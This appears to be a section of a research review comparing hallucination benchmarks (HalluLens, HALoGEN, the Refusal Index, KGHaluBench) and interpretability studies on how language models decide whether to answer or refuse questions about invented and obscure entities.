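The two studies may also differ in how obscure their real items are. Jung and Gonen's rare concepts appear at most 15 times in a public collection of training text. A paper with fewer than 50 citations can easily appear more often than that, since every paper that cites it normally prints its title. If traces of a real thing in the training text lead models to guess, they should guess more about such a paper than about a rare concept. Models might then guess only slightly more about the rarest concepts than about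 invented ones, but much more about slightly better-known works. This would fit Jung and Gonen's finding that models decline questions about invented and rare concepts in similar ways.

Fan and colleagues do not compare how the models rank on invented works with how they rank on niche ones, so their experiment is not evidence for or against using probes to rank models. But ranking becomes harder as models improve on probes. If one model accepts one of 50 invented works and another accepts two, repeating the test could easily reverse their order. The same two models might fabricate answers about roughly 15 and 25 of 50 niche works, a difference that would barely show in the probe results.

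## HalluLens and HALoGEN: ranking the same models on invented names and real facts

Two benchmarks from 2025 each tested the same models on both invented names and real facts. Their published scores can be used to check whether the models that accept the most invented names also give the most false answers about real things. In *HalluLens*, 13 models answered questions about invented names, short questions about real facts, and requests for longer answers. Models that accepted fewer invented names also tended to give fewer wrong answers to the short questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. The correlation with unsupported claims in long answers was only 0.48.

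### Three tests for 13 models

The invented names come in two sets: 8,000 scrambled names of species and medicines, and 1,950 names of made-up businesses, events and product brands. Language models invented the names in the second set, such as Storyhouse, a fictional Hong Kong bookstore. Bang and colleagues searched the web to make sure that these names did not exist. Each model's false acceptance rate is the average of its rates on the two sets.

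The short questions are about facts from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 5,000 of them, each with an answer of a word or phrase. Bang and colleagues divided the pages into ten levels of prominence, based on the links between pages, and drew equally from each level, but they used only pages marked as good quality. Even the hardest questions are therefore about things with a decent Wikipedia article, while users also ask about people and works that have none.

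For the long answers, the models responded to 250 requests, such as one to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Another model split each answer into claims and compared them with Wikipedia passages. A model's precision is the average share of its claims that the passages support.

This is the least reliable of the three tests. The automatic checker matched human readers' judgments on only 77% of claims, partly because it often failed to find the relevant passage. When it finds no support for a true claim, it counts the claim as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues also left out the less prominent half of the pages, because models would have declined too many requests about them. The long answers are therefore weak evidence about obscure real entities.

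### Comparing the rankings

Bang and colleagues noticed that models with low false acceptance rates tend to refuse many answerable questions. But they report correlations only between different groups of invented names. The correlations below with real questions are new calculations from the scores in the first version of their paper (April 2025).

The error rate here is the share of all short questions that a model answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 16.9% of the questions and got 48.4% of those wrong, so its rate is 8.2%. The table ranks the models from best to worst on both tests, and the last column gives the squared difference between the two ranks.

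| Model | Invented names accepted | Rank | Short questions answered wrongly | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 1 | 11.6% | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 2 | 8.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 3 | 17.9% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 4 | 65.6% | 10 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 5 | 24.4% | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 6 | 18.7% | 4 | 4 |
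| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1% | 7 | 58.6% | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 8 | 40.1% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 9 | 55.2% | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 10 | 43.3% | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4% | 11 | 73.4% | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 12 | 74.7% | 12 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 13 | 74.9% | 13 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the sum of the squared differences, which is 60 here. For *n* models, the formula is:

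*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

With 13 models, this gives 1 − 360/2184, or about 0.84.

Kendall's tau is lower at 0.69, as it usually is for the same data. The two tests put 66 of the 78 pairs of models in the same order. The two sets of invented names put only 62 pairs in the same order, so the average false acceptance rate matches the ranking on real questions slightly better than the two sets match each other. This is the best evidence so far that tests with invented names can rank models by their wrong answers about real things.

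The correlation is weaker for other measures, and it depends on the kind of invented name.

| Measure on real questions | Average of both sets | Scrambled species and medicines | Made-up businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: wrong, as a share of all | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Short questions: wrong, as a share of those answered | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Short questions: refused | -0.82 | -0.59 | -0.80 |
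| Long answers: unsupported claims | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The correlation of -0.82 with refusals suggests that much of the agreement comes from general caution. Models that accept few invented names also tend to refuse many of the short questions, and they can't give a wrong answer to a question they refuse. Bang and colleagues count all of these refusals as false refusals, because every short question has an answer in Wikipedia.

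The false acceptance rate is almost uncorrelated (-0.05) with the share of short questions a model answers correctly. A buyer could use the rate to find models that give fewer wrong answers, but it wouldn't help them find models that answer more questions correctly.

### A cautious model and a knowledgeable one

Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o show why the correlation is weaker for long answers. Llama accepted only 13% of the invented names, the second-lowest rate. It also gave wrong answers to only 8% of the short questions, because it refused 83% of them, and it answered just 9% correctly. When asked for long answers, it refused only 23% of the time, so its lack of knowledge mattered more, and Wikipedia supported only 45% of its claims.

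GPT-4o accepted 42% of the invented names, a higher rate than nine of the other models. But it had the highest precision in long answers, at 71%, and answered the most short questions correctly, at 53%. Someone who asked GPT-4o and Llama about Cyclone Bejisa would probably read fewer false claims from GPT-4o, although Llama did far better on invented names.

Ignoring the requests for long answers that Llama refused could overstate how much it fabricates, since a refusal contains no false claims. Counting each refusal as an answer with no unsupported claims lowers Llama's average share of unsupported claims from 55% to 42% and leaves GPT-4o's at 29%. Across all 13 models, this change raises the correlation between that share and the false acceptance rate from 0.48 to 0.62.

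These two models account for about three-quarters of the total squared difference between the ranking on invented names and the ranking on long answers. The other models' positions in the two rankings are much closer, but precision still varies considerably among models with similar false acceptance rates.

### Everyday names and scrambled names

On every measure in the table, results for made-up businesses, events and products matched the results on real facts more closely than results for scrambled species and medicine names did. The first set is also more like what users ask about. But choosing the better set after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, and a few models account for much of the difference.

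Claude 3 Haiku has the largest effect. It accepted 69% of the scrambled names, more than any model except Mistral's two, but only 10% of the everyday ones. Its acceptance rate was highest for invented plants (93%) and bacteria (97%). It refused 64% of the real questions.

A scientific name may prompt a model to answer because parts of it, such as the genus, carry information. Bang and colleagues read the Claude models' replies and found that the models often expressed uncertainty but still treated the species as real. In one reply, the model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could say with confidence. The plant does not exist, so it is reasonable to count the reply as an acceptance, but a yes-or-no score does not record that the reply gives the user some warning.

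The Gemma models' refusal to discuss any medicine has the opposite effect, making them look much better at recognising invented names. After checking a sample of the replies, Bang and colleagues set the models' false acceptance rate for medicines to zero. Gemma 2 9B accepted 78% of the scrambled names for animals, plants and bacteria, but 59% of the scrambled names overall. Refusing to give medical information can therefore lower a model's false acceptance rate by almost 20 percentage points without making it any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

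Leaving out medicines for all 13 models hardly changes the correlation between their results on scrambled names and their wrong answers to short questions, which stays at about 0.63. Gemma's refusals therefore do not explain why the scrambled names predict less well.

Neither set gives a reliable estimate of how often a model answers real questions wrongly. Across the 13 models, the average false acceptance rate was 24% for everyday names and 58% for scrambled ones, while the models answered 44% of the short questions wrongly. The average of the two sets, 41%, is close to that figure but far off for some models. It was 30% for Qwen 2.5 14B, which gave 66% wrong answers, and 40% for Claude 3 Haiku, which gave 19%.

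Bang and colleagues also placed the invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, fairly often or very often. According to the main text, the false acceptance rate was lowest for the middle group, but according to the appendix it was highest. Both explain the result by saying that models hallucinate more near the edge of their knowledge. This fits only the appendix, so the main text may contain an error. The result is too uncertain to be evidence for or against Fan and colleagues' idea that partial familiarity leads models to guess.

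### How much 13 models can establish

Bang and colleagues ran every test three times with new questions, and each model's results changed little. The main uncertainty comes from the small number of models. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.45 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.84 and -0.13 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.48. The second interval includes zero, and the two overlap so much that the difference between short and long answers could be due to the choice of models.

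These intervals also wrongly treat the 13 models as independent. The models come from only six developers, and four are versions of Llama. The tests also share a judge. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested, classified each reply about an invented name or a short question as a refusal or not. As in PhantomBench, sharing a judge could make the rankings look more alike.

The two Mistral models account for most of the correlation between accepting invented names and making unsupported claims in long answers. They accepted more than 80% of the invented names and had the worst results on both short questions and long answers. Without them, that correlation falls from 0.48 to 0.15, and the correlation with wrong answers to short questions falls from 0.84 to 0.73.

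The probes would be less useful to a buyer who has already ruled out the worst models. Six models accepted between 37% and 42% of the invented names, but their rates of wrong answers to the short questions ranged from 19% to 59%. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B are at opposite ends of that second range, although their false acceptance rates differ by less than half a percentage point.

Qwen 2.5 14B is the clearest case of a model that did well on invented names but poorly on real facts. It had the fourth-lowest false acceptance rate and accepted only 11% of the made-up businesses, events and products. Yet it refused only 16% of the short questions and got 78% of the rest wrong. This fits the rival hypothesis that a model can decline questions about unfamiliar names and still guess about real things it has seen but doesn't know well. Qwen accounts for 36 of the 60 points in the sum of squared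 differences. One such model among 13 leaves the overall correlation high, but several would lower it sharply.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlation may not hold for current models. The 13 models' false acceptance rates ranged from 7% to 86%, which makes them easy to rank. If most current models have low rates, they will be more like the six closely matched models than the full group. Training aimed at invented names would also weaken the correlation if it produced more models like Qwen 2.5 14B.

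### A change between two versions of Llama

*HalluLens* also includes two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.1 and 3.3. Comparing them gives a rough idea of whether errors about real things change along with the false acceptance rate.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names accepted | 24% | 41% |
| Short questions refused | 52% | 20% |
| Short questions answered correctly | 30% | 40% |
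| Short questions answered wrongly | 18% | 40% |
| Claims supported in long answers | 54% | 52% |

The newer version was more willing to answer both kinds of question. Its false acceptance rate rose by 17 percentage points and its wrong answers to short questions by 22. Someone could have predicted more errors on short questions from the rise in accepted invented names alone, but not the increase in correct answers. The precision of long answers barely changed.

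Llama 3.3 answered about 32 more of every 100 short questions than Llama 3.1 did. About 30% of those additional answers were right, compared with 63% of Llama 3.1's answers. Llama 3.1's refusals were therefore partly selective, since it more often refused questions it was likely to get wrong.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the change affected how readily they answer in general. The comparison is therefore not evidence about training a model specifically to reject invented names.

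### Nine tasks and three reasons to refuse

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tested 14 models on nine tasks, with 10,923 prompts in total. Six of the tasks call for an answer, including writing biographies, summarising news articles and writing Python programs. In the other three, the model should refuse because the request contains a mistake:

- **Impossible meetings:** the model has to describe a famous meeting between two people who were never alive at the same time, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt.
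- **References for false claims:** the model has to list scientific papers that support a false statement, such as the claim that chloroquine can cure coronavirus.
- **Lists that are too long:** the model has to name more things than exist, such as two continents with the letter "v" in their names.

The meetings are the closest to fictitious-entity probes because the event is invented, but the people are real and well known. A model that knows when they lived can work out that they never met, whereas it has no such facts to reason from when asked about a fictional bookstore. A good score on this task may therefore partly reflect knowledge of when the people lived.

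Ravichander and colleagues ranked the models on each task by a utility score. On tasks that call for an answer, the score is the average share of correct facts, with a refusal counting as zero. Llama 2 70B, for example, wrote 65% of the requested biographies, and 66% of the facts in them were correct, so its score was about 0.43. On the other three tasks, the score is the share of requests the model refuses.

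HALoGEN compared model rankings across domains using Spearman's correlation and found that no single domain strongly predicted the others. Summarising and simplifying text, which both depend on a supplied document, gave similar rankings. The ranking on biographies was positively but far from perfectly correlated with the rankings on other tasks.

In a recalculation from the published scores, the impossible meetings have a correlation of 0.44 with biographies, 0.22 with lists that are too long and 0.03 with references for false claims. The last figure depends heavily on Alpaca 7B, an early model that answered only 3% of the requests for references but accepted 87% of the impossible meetings. Without Alpaca, the correlation is 0.29, which is still low.

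The utility score penalises a model for refusing to write a biography, so it is not the best measure for this purpose. Ranking the models instead by the share of false facts in the biographies they did write raises the correlation with results on the impossible meetings to 0.63. This is similar to the results for *HalluLens* and similarly uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Knowledge of people's lives could explain much of the correlation, since it helps a model both to write an accurate biography and to notice that two people could not have met.

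### Perfect scores on one task

Four models rejected 100% of the impossible meetings, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The table compares them with Alpaca and Mistral 7B, which accepted most of the meetings.

| Model | Impossible meetings accepted | Requests for references answered | Overlong lists attempted | False facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 48% | 39% | 13% |
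| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 73% | 55% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 81% | 80% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 76% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 87% | 3% | 70% | 61% |

Llama 2 7B denied every invented meeting but answered 82% of the requests for references to support false claims. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the titles it gave in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and could not find about 76% of them. A model that reliably denies invented meetings can therefore still invent references.

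Mistral 7B accepted most of the impossible meetings but was the best of all 14 models at refusing to complete the overlong lists. Models that were good at refusing one kind of mistaken request were not reliably good at refusing another. One task requires a model to notice impossible dates, another a false scientific claim, and the third a wrong number. The low correlations between the tasks don't rule out a general habit of guessing, but they suggest it is only one of several influences on the scores.

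The meetings test is also too easy to distinguish GPT-4 from Llama 2 7B. Both models got perfect scores, although 13% of the facts in GPT-4's biographies were false, compared with 51% in Llama's.

### Larger models know more but do not always refuse more

Probes may be a poor way to compare small models with large ones, because model size did not affect both kinds of test equally. Ravichander and colleagues found that larger Llama models hallucinated less than smaller ones on four of the six tasks that called for an answer, but they found no such pattern on the tasks that called for a refusal. Llama 2 7B attempted half of the overlong lists, while the 13B version attempted 95% and the 70B version 80%.

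The three sizes of Llama 3.1 in *HalluLens* show a similar difference. The smallest model answered 9% of the short questions correctly, the middle one 30% and the largest 32%. Their false acceptance rates were 13%, 24% and 7%, respectively. The middle model did worst on the invented names, although it answered more than three times as many real questions correctly as the smallest.

The 70-billion-parameter model also gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the smallest model, so the ranking by false acceptance has some basis. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the 70-billion-parameter model is better, because it gave 12 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions, while the smallest model gave about as many of each. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the smallest model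 does less net harm.

### Errors about facts in the training data

Models sometimes give false answers about real things even though their training data contains the right information. In one test, Ravichander and colleagues asked models whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but models often named a senator and gave that person the wrong college.

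They then checked 500 of these questions for six models against public collections of text that the developers had used, or probably used, for training. These collections commonly contained the correct college. This is only indirect evidence of what the Llama models learned from, since their full training data is not public. It still suggests that many of the errors came from failing to recall or use available information rather than from never having seen it.

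HALoGEN rarely found both names in the same document when models accepted an invented meeting between two historical figures. As expected, these meetings had little basis in the training text. A test with invented names likewise shows what a model does when it has no relevant fact to recall, but it cannot measure how often the model mixes up facts that appeared in its training data, such as a real senator's college.

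## The Refusal Index: telling general caution from knowledge of one's limits

In *HalluLens*, the models that accepted the fewest invented names also tended to refuse the most questions about real facts. These models may refuse only when they don't know the answer, or they may be cautious in general. Telling the two apart requires questions the model could have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to calculate a Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's refusals match its errors.

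### A cut-off on familiarity

Suppose each question has some level of familiarity to a model, which answers if that level is above a cut-off and abstains if it is below. The model's behaviour then depends on where the cut-off lies and how well familiarity separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, the cut-off is called the criterion and the separation is called sensitivity, or discrimination.

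Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that GPT-4o behaves roughly like this. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, recorded its confidence in each answer, and then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and the likelihood changed gradually on either side of that point. It abstained on 57% of the questions, while Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4%, which suggests that Llama's cut-off is much lower.

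A model might decline to answer a question about an invented name only because the name is unfamiliar, which is not quite the same as lacking confidence in an answer. In both cases, the model's general caution and its knowledge of its limits matter.

### Two models with the same probe score

Two imaginary models, M and N, each know the answers to 40 of 100 obscure real questions. For each type of question, their familiarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

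| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Average familiarity, invented names | 50 | 30 |
| Average familiarity, real questions it can't answer | 55 | 35 |
| Average familiarity, real questions it can answer | 60 | 60 |
| Cut-off | 63 | 43 |

Both cut-offs are 1.3 standard deviations above the average for invented names, so both models have a false acceptance rate of about 10%. For the real questions, M's cut-off is 0.3 standard deviations above its average for the 40 it can answer, so it answers 38% of them, or about 15.

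| Out of 100 obscure real questions | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 15 | 38 |
| Refused, though it knew the answer | 25 | 2 |
| Answered wrongly | 13 | 13 |
| Refused, and didn't know the answer | 47 | 47 |

The standard formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, express the difference in two numbers:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

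*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

*H* is the share of answerable questions that the model answers, *F* is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations. M has a discrimination (*d′*) of 0.5 and a criterion (*c*) of 0.55, where a positive criterion means caution. N has a discrimination of 2.5 and a criterion of -0.45. M gets its good probe score by being cautious. N is less cautious but gets the same score because it is much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

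Both models give 13 wrong answers, so the probes would not mislead a buyer who cares only about false statements. But the totals match only because the real questions N can't answer are just slightly more familiar to it than invented names. Fan and colleagues suggest that traces in the training data make little-known works seem answerable to a model. If those traces raised N's average familiarity with the real questions it can't answer from 35 to 45, it would give about 35 wrong answers instead of 13, but its false acceptance rate would still be 10%.

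The example also assumes that familiarity varies equally for all types of question. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found that the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones, about twice as much in the most extreme case. If familiarity with answerable questions varied twice as much in the example, N would answer 32 of them correctly instead of 38, and M would answer 18 instead of 15, so N would still do much better.

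The cut-off can also move on its own. Dong and colleagues retrained four open models so that their cut-offs shifted without a significant change in discrimination. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares two generations of DeepSeek's models and finds almost the same discrimination (1.27 and 1.32), but a clear shift towards acting in the newer one. Both studies are about when a model should act, for example by using a tool, so they are only indirect evidence about factual questions. If factual recall works similarly, a developer could lower a model's false acceptance rate without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

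### How the Refusal Index works

For each question, a model has some probability of refusing and some probability of being wrong if it has to answer. The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between these two probabilities across all the questions. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors, however often it refuses.

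A single run doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, it has to answer the questions it refused. Each question then falls into one of the four groups in the table for models M and N, depending on whether the model first refused it and whether its answer was right.

Pan and colleagues assume that the tendencies to refuse and to err follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and they find the correlation *ρ* that best reproduces the four counts. They then convert it into a rank correlation:

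Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2)

The Refusal Index would be about 0.3 for the imaginary model M and 0.9 for N, although their probe scores are identical. It could not be calculated from the probes themselves, because the probability of error is the same for every invented name and so cannot correlate with anything.

The estimate agrees fairly well with a more direct method. Pan and colleagues asked models each question 100 times, counted the refusals, and measured how well the counts separated right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between this measure and the index was 0.85.

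The Refusal Index study covers 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and five datasets. Two of the datasets are closed-book: SimpleQA and the short Wikipedia questions from *HalluLens*. The other three supply a text that lacks the answer, contradicts itself or contains a false statement. None of the five is a test with invented names, so the study does not measure how well scores on such tests predict the index.

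The table shows six of the models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 5% | 93% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 34% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 39% | 42% | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6% | 15% | 79% | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5% | 24% | 71% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.12 |

The two Gemini models refused equally often, but Flash was much better than Flash-Lite at choosing which questions to refuse. GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same index, but Gemini gave more than twice as many wrong answers because it refused far less often. A high index doesn't make a model useful either, since Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest in the table and answered only 2% of the questions correctly.

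### Does the index rank models more consistently?

Pan and colleagues gave models instructions ranging from mildly to very cautious. Across five models, the index typically varied by 9% of its average value and the refusal rate by 39%. The index varied more for Gemma 3 12B, by 23%. Telling a model to be careful therefore mostly changes how often it refuses, and does little to improve its choice of which questions to refuse.

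The index ranked models less consistently than refusal rates did. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight settings, four with different instructions on SimpleQA and four on other tests. They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. It was 0.86 for refusal rates and 0.47 for the index, while random rankings would score 0.25.

They argue that the index is more consistent once the effects of accuracy and refusal rate are removed. After that adjustment, *W* is 0.49 for the index and 0.30 for the refusal rate. But adjusting the refusal rate for itself leaves little but noise, so this comparison was bound to favour the index. A fairer comparison is with scores that combine accuracy and refusals, such as the share of attempted answers that are right. Their *W* fell to between 0.32 and 0.39 after the same adjustment. The index seems to capture something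 these scores miss, but it does not rank models more consistently than a simple refusal rate.

Noise may be part of the reason. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the index is a weaker signal than accuracy, and it needs about 25% more questions than the combined scores to be equally precise. Models may also differ less in how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge than in how cautious they are, which would make them harder to rank.

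The high figure for refusal rates is a point in favor of tests with invented names. If a model's general caution carries over from one set of questions to another, a test that measures caution can rank models by how often they will decline other questions.

### Equal caution, different knowledge

Models that decline equally often can fabricate at different rates. In *KGHaluBench*, where models describe real entities and are invited to decline unfamiliar ones, three models declined about half the time.

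| Model | Abstained | Matched the right description | False account | False, as a share of accounts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 83% | 7% | 8% |

GPT-oss-20B abstained slightly more than GPT-5-mini but gave more than five times as many false accounts. GPT-5 rarely abstained but gave no more false accounts than Claude Sonnet 4, because it recognised most of the entities. Matching the description is a fairly low bar, though, since even when GPT-5 did so, it got wrong or left out about 24% of the specific facts requested.

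Even the benchmark's clearest example of caution is ambiguous. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B described equally many entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated about half as often because it abstained far more. If Llama abstained only on entities it didn't know, users lost no correct answers. But if it abstained at random, it could have described about 56% of the entities correctly, instead of 39%, by answering every time. A second run that required Llama to always answer would show which is closer to the truth.

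### Pairing invented names with real ones

Interpreting a false acceptance rate therefore requires a comparison with results on real questions. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions with known answers and on questions with no supportable answer, many of them about invented names. Qwen3-8B abstained on all of the unanswerable questions, which would put it first on a test made only of such questions. But it also abstained on 36% of the answerable questions and got 34% of them right. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and only 6% of the answerable ones, and got 48% of the answerable ones right.

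The real questions also need to resemble the invented ones. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the wording of their questions, with no knowledge of the facts. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it picked out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "composer" were typical of the unanswerable questions. A language model could use similar clues to reject invented names and so appear to know its limits.

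A better comparison would use the same question templates for both sets, as Fan and colleagues did, with real names of the same kind and similar obscurity. It would also include a second run in which the model must answer the questions it refused. Suppose a model rejects 95% of invented painters but also declines 80% of questions about real, little-known ones. If it gets half of the declined questions right when made to answer, much of its probe score comes from general caution. If it gets nearly all of them wrong, it was mostly declining questions it couldn't answer. Testers would have to find correct answers for the real questions, which invented names don't require, but short questions about dates or authors keep that work manageable.

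### The value of plain caution

General caution still protects users from false answers, and Jung and Gonen's results suggest that it extends from invented concepts to existing ones. Qwen3-8B was indiscriminately cautious, but it answered at most 30% of the answerable questions wrongly, compared with up to 46% for Qwen3.5-9B. A user who wanted only to avoid false answers would have been right to follow the probe score and choose Qwen3-8B.

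Abstaining can also lose a model many right answers, as Kumaran and colleagues' results show. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. When it could abstain and was told it was "better to be safe than sorry", it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. It avoided about 23 wrong answers per 100 questions but gave up about 34 right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

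On these figures, abstaining is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times the benefit of a right one. The threshold would probably be lower on open questions about obscure things, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time by chance, while a guess at an obscure author or date is rarely right. Jackson and colleagues make a similar judgment in the headline score of *AA-Omniscience*, which penalises a wrong guess more than an abstention. Even an indiscriminately cautious model may be the better choice for a medical question, where a wrong answer could injure someone. The same caution would mostly be a nuisance to someone looking up the date of a minor painting, who would check the answer anyway.

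## Inside the model: how a familiar name switches off refusal

Researchers have found that several language models have an internal familiarity signal that changes whether they answer or refuse. The signal mostly reflects whether the model recognises a name, which would explain why invented names are easy to reject and why a model may still fabricate when it recognises a name but lacks the fact a user asks for.

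### Features for known and unknown names

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large collection:

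*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the list of numbers and *b* is a constant. Each *d* is a pattern called a feature, and each *a* is how active that feature is. Training penalises inaccurate sums and sums that use many features, so almost every *a* is zero for any one token. The active features often match concepts people can recognise.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that show whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They took about 35,000 real basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

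All the unknown entities are therefore real, and the model may have seen some of their names often. The discarded entities are those about which a model got exactly one fact right, so the study does not show how the features respond to partly known entities.

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often known and unknown entities activated it. They chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity, and these were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature also responds to invented names, such as the player "Wilson Brown" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It is active even in a sentence that contains no request, about having just watched the film "20 Angry Men", so it doesn't depend on which fact a user wants.

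A feature chosen using real entities thus also detects invented ones. If refusals depend on it, a model that rejects invented names should also decline questions about real things it knows nothing about. This fits Jung and Gonen's study, in which models declined questions about invented and rare concepts in a similar way.

However, the feature is far from a perfect detector. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ends, so the models should have no information about them. The unknown-entity feature was active on only 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some titles may still have appeared in the training data, for example because an older song has the same name.

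Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07 at most) between the features' activity and how predictable each token was in ordinary web text. They checked this because unfamiliar names are hard to predict, so the features might simply have been responding to surprising words.

### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it read questions about unknown entities. Without any change, the model refused some questions and made up answers to others. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature, it refused almost 100% of questions about every type of entity. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model fabricate details about the invented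 Wilson Brown.

Turning up the unknown-entity feature also made Gemma decline a question about an obscure real person. Asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma without this change answered "Berlin, Germany", although it had no reliable information about him. With the feature turned up moderately, it answered that it had no access to such personal details, and at a higher setting that it couldn't find any information about him. At the next setting, however, its answer described him as a professional soccer player. In the main experiment, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal, so the experiment shows what the feature can do when strongly amplified, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary refusal.

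The features also influence how a model retrieves facts. Components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and some of them retrieve facts about a named entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head retrieves the team names "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend less to the name when the unknown-entity feature is turned up, and more when the known-entity feature is turned up. Recognition may therefore determine whether the model tries to look up a fact before it has established that it has the fact.

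Results for the other two models were similar but weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-entity feature raised refusals, but the known-entity feature did not lower them.

### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features activated or suppressed which others for a given prompt. They then changed those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

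One prompt was about an invented sportsman, Michael Batkin. When Haiku had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it added "pickleball". Training on text encourages this kind of guess, because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any chat with a user activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the refusal and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears. To answer a question, the model has to suppress both groups.

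Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so Haiku replies "Basketball". Batkin's name doesn't suppress them, so Haiku refuses to answer.

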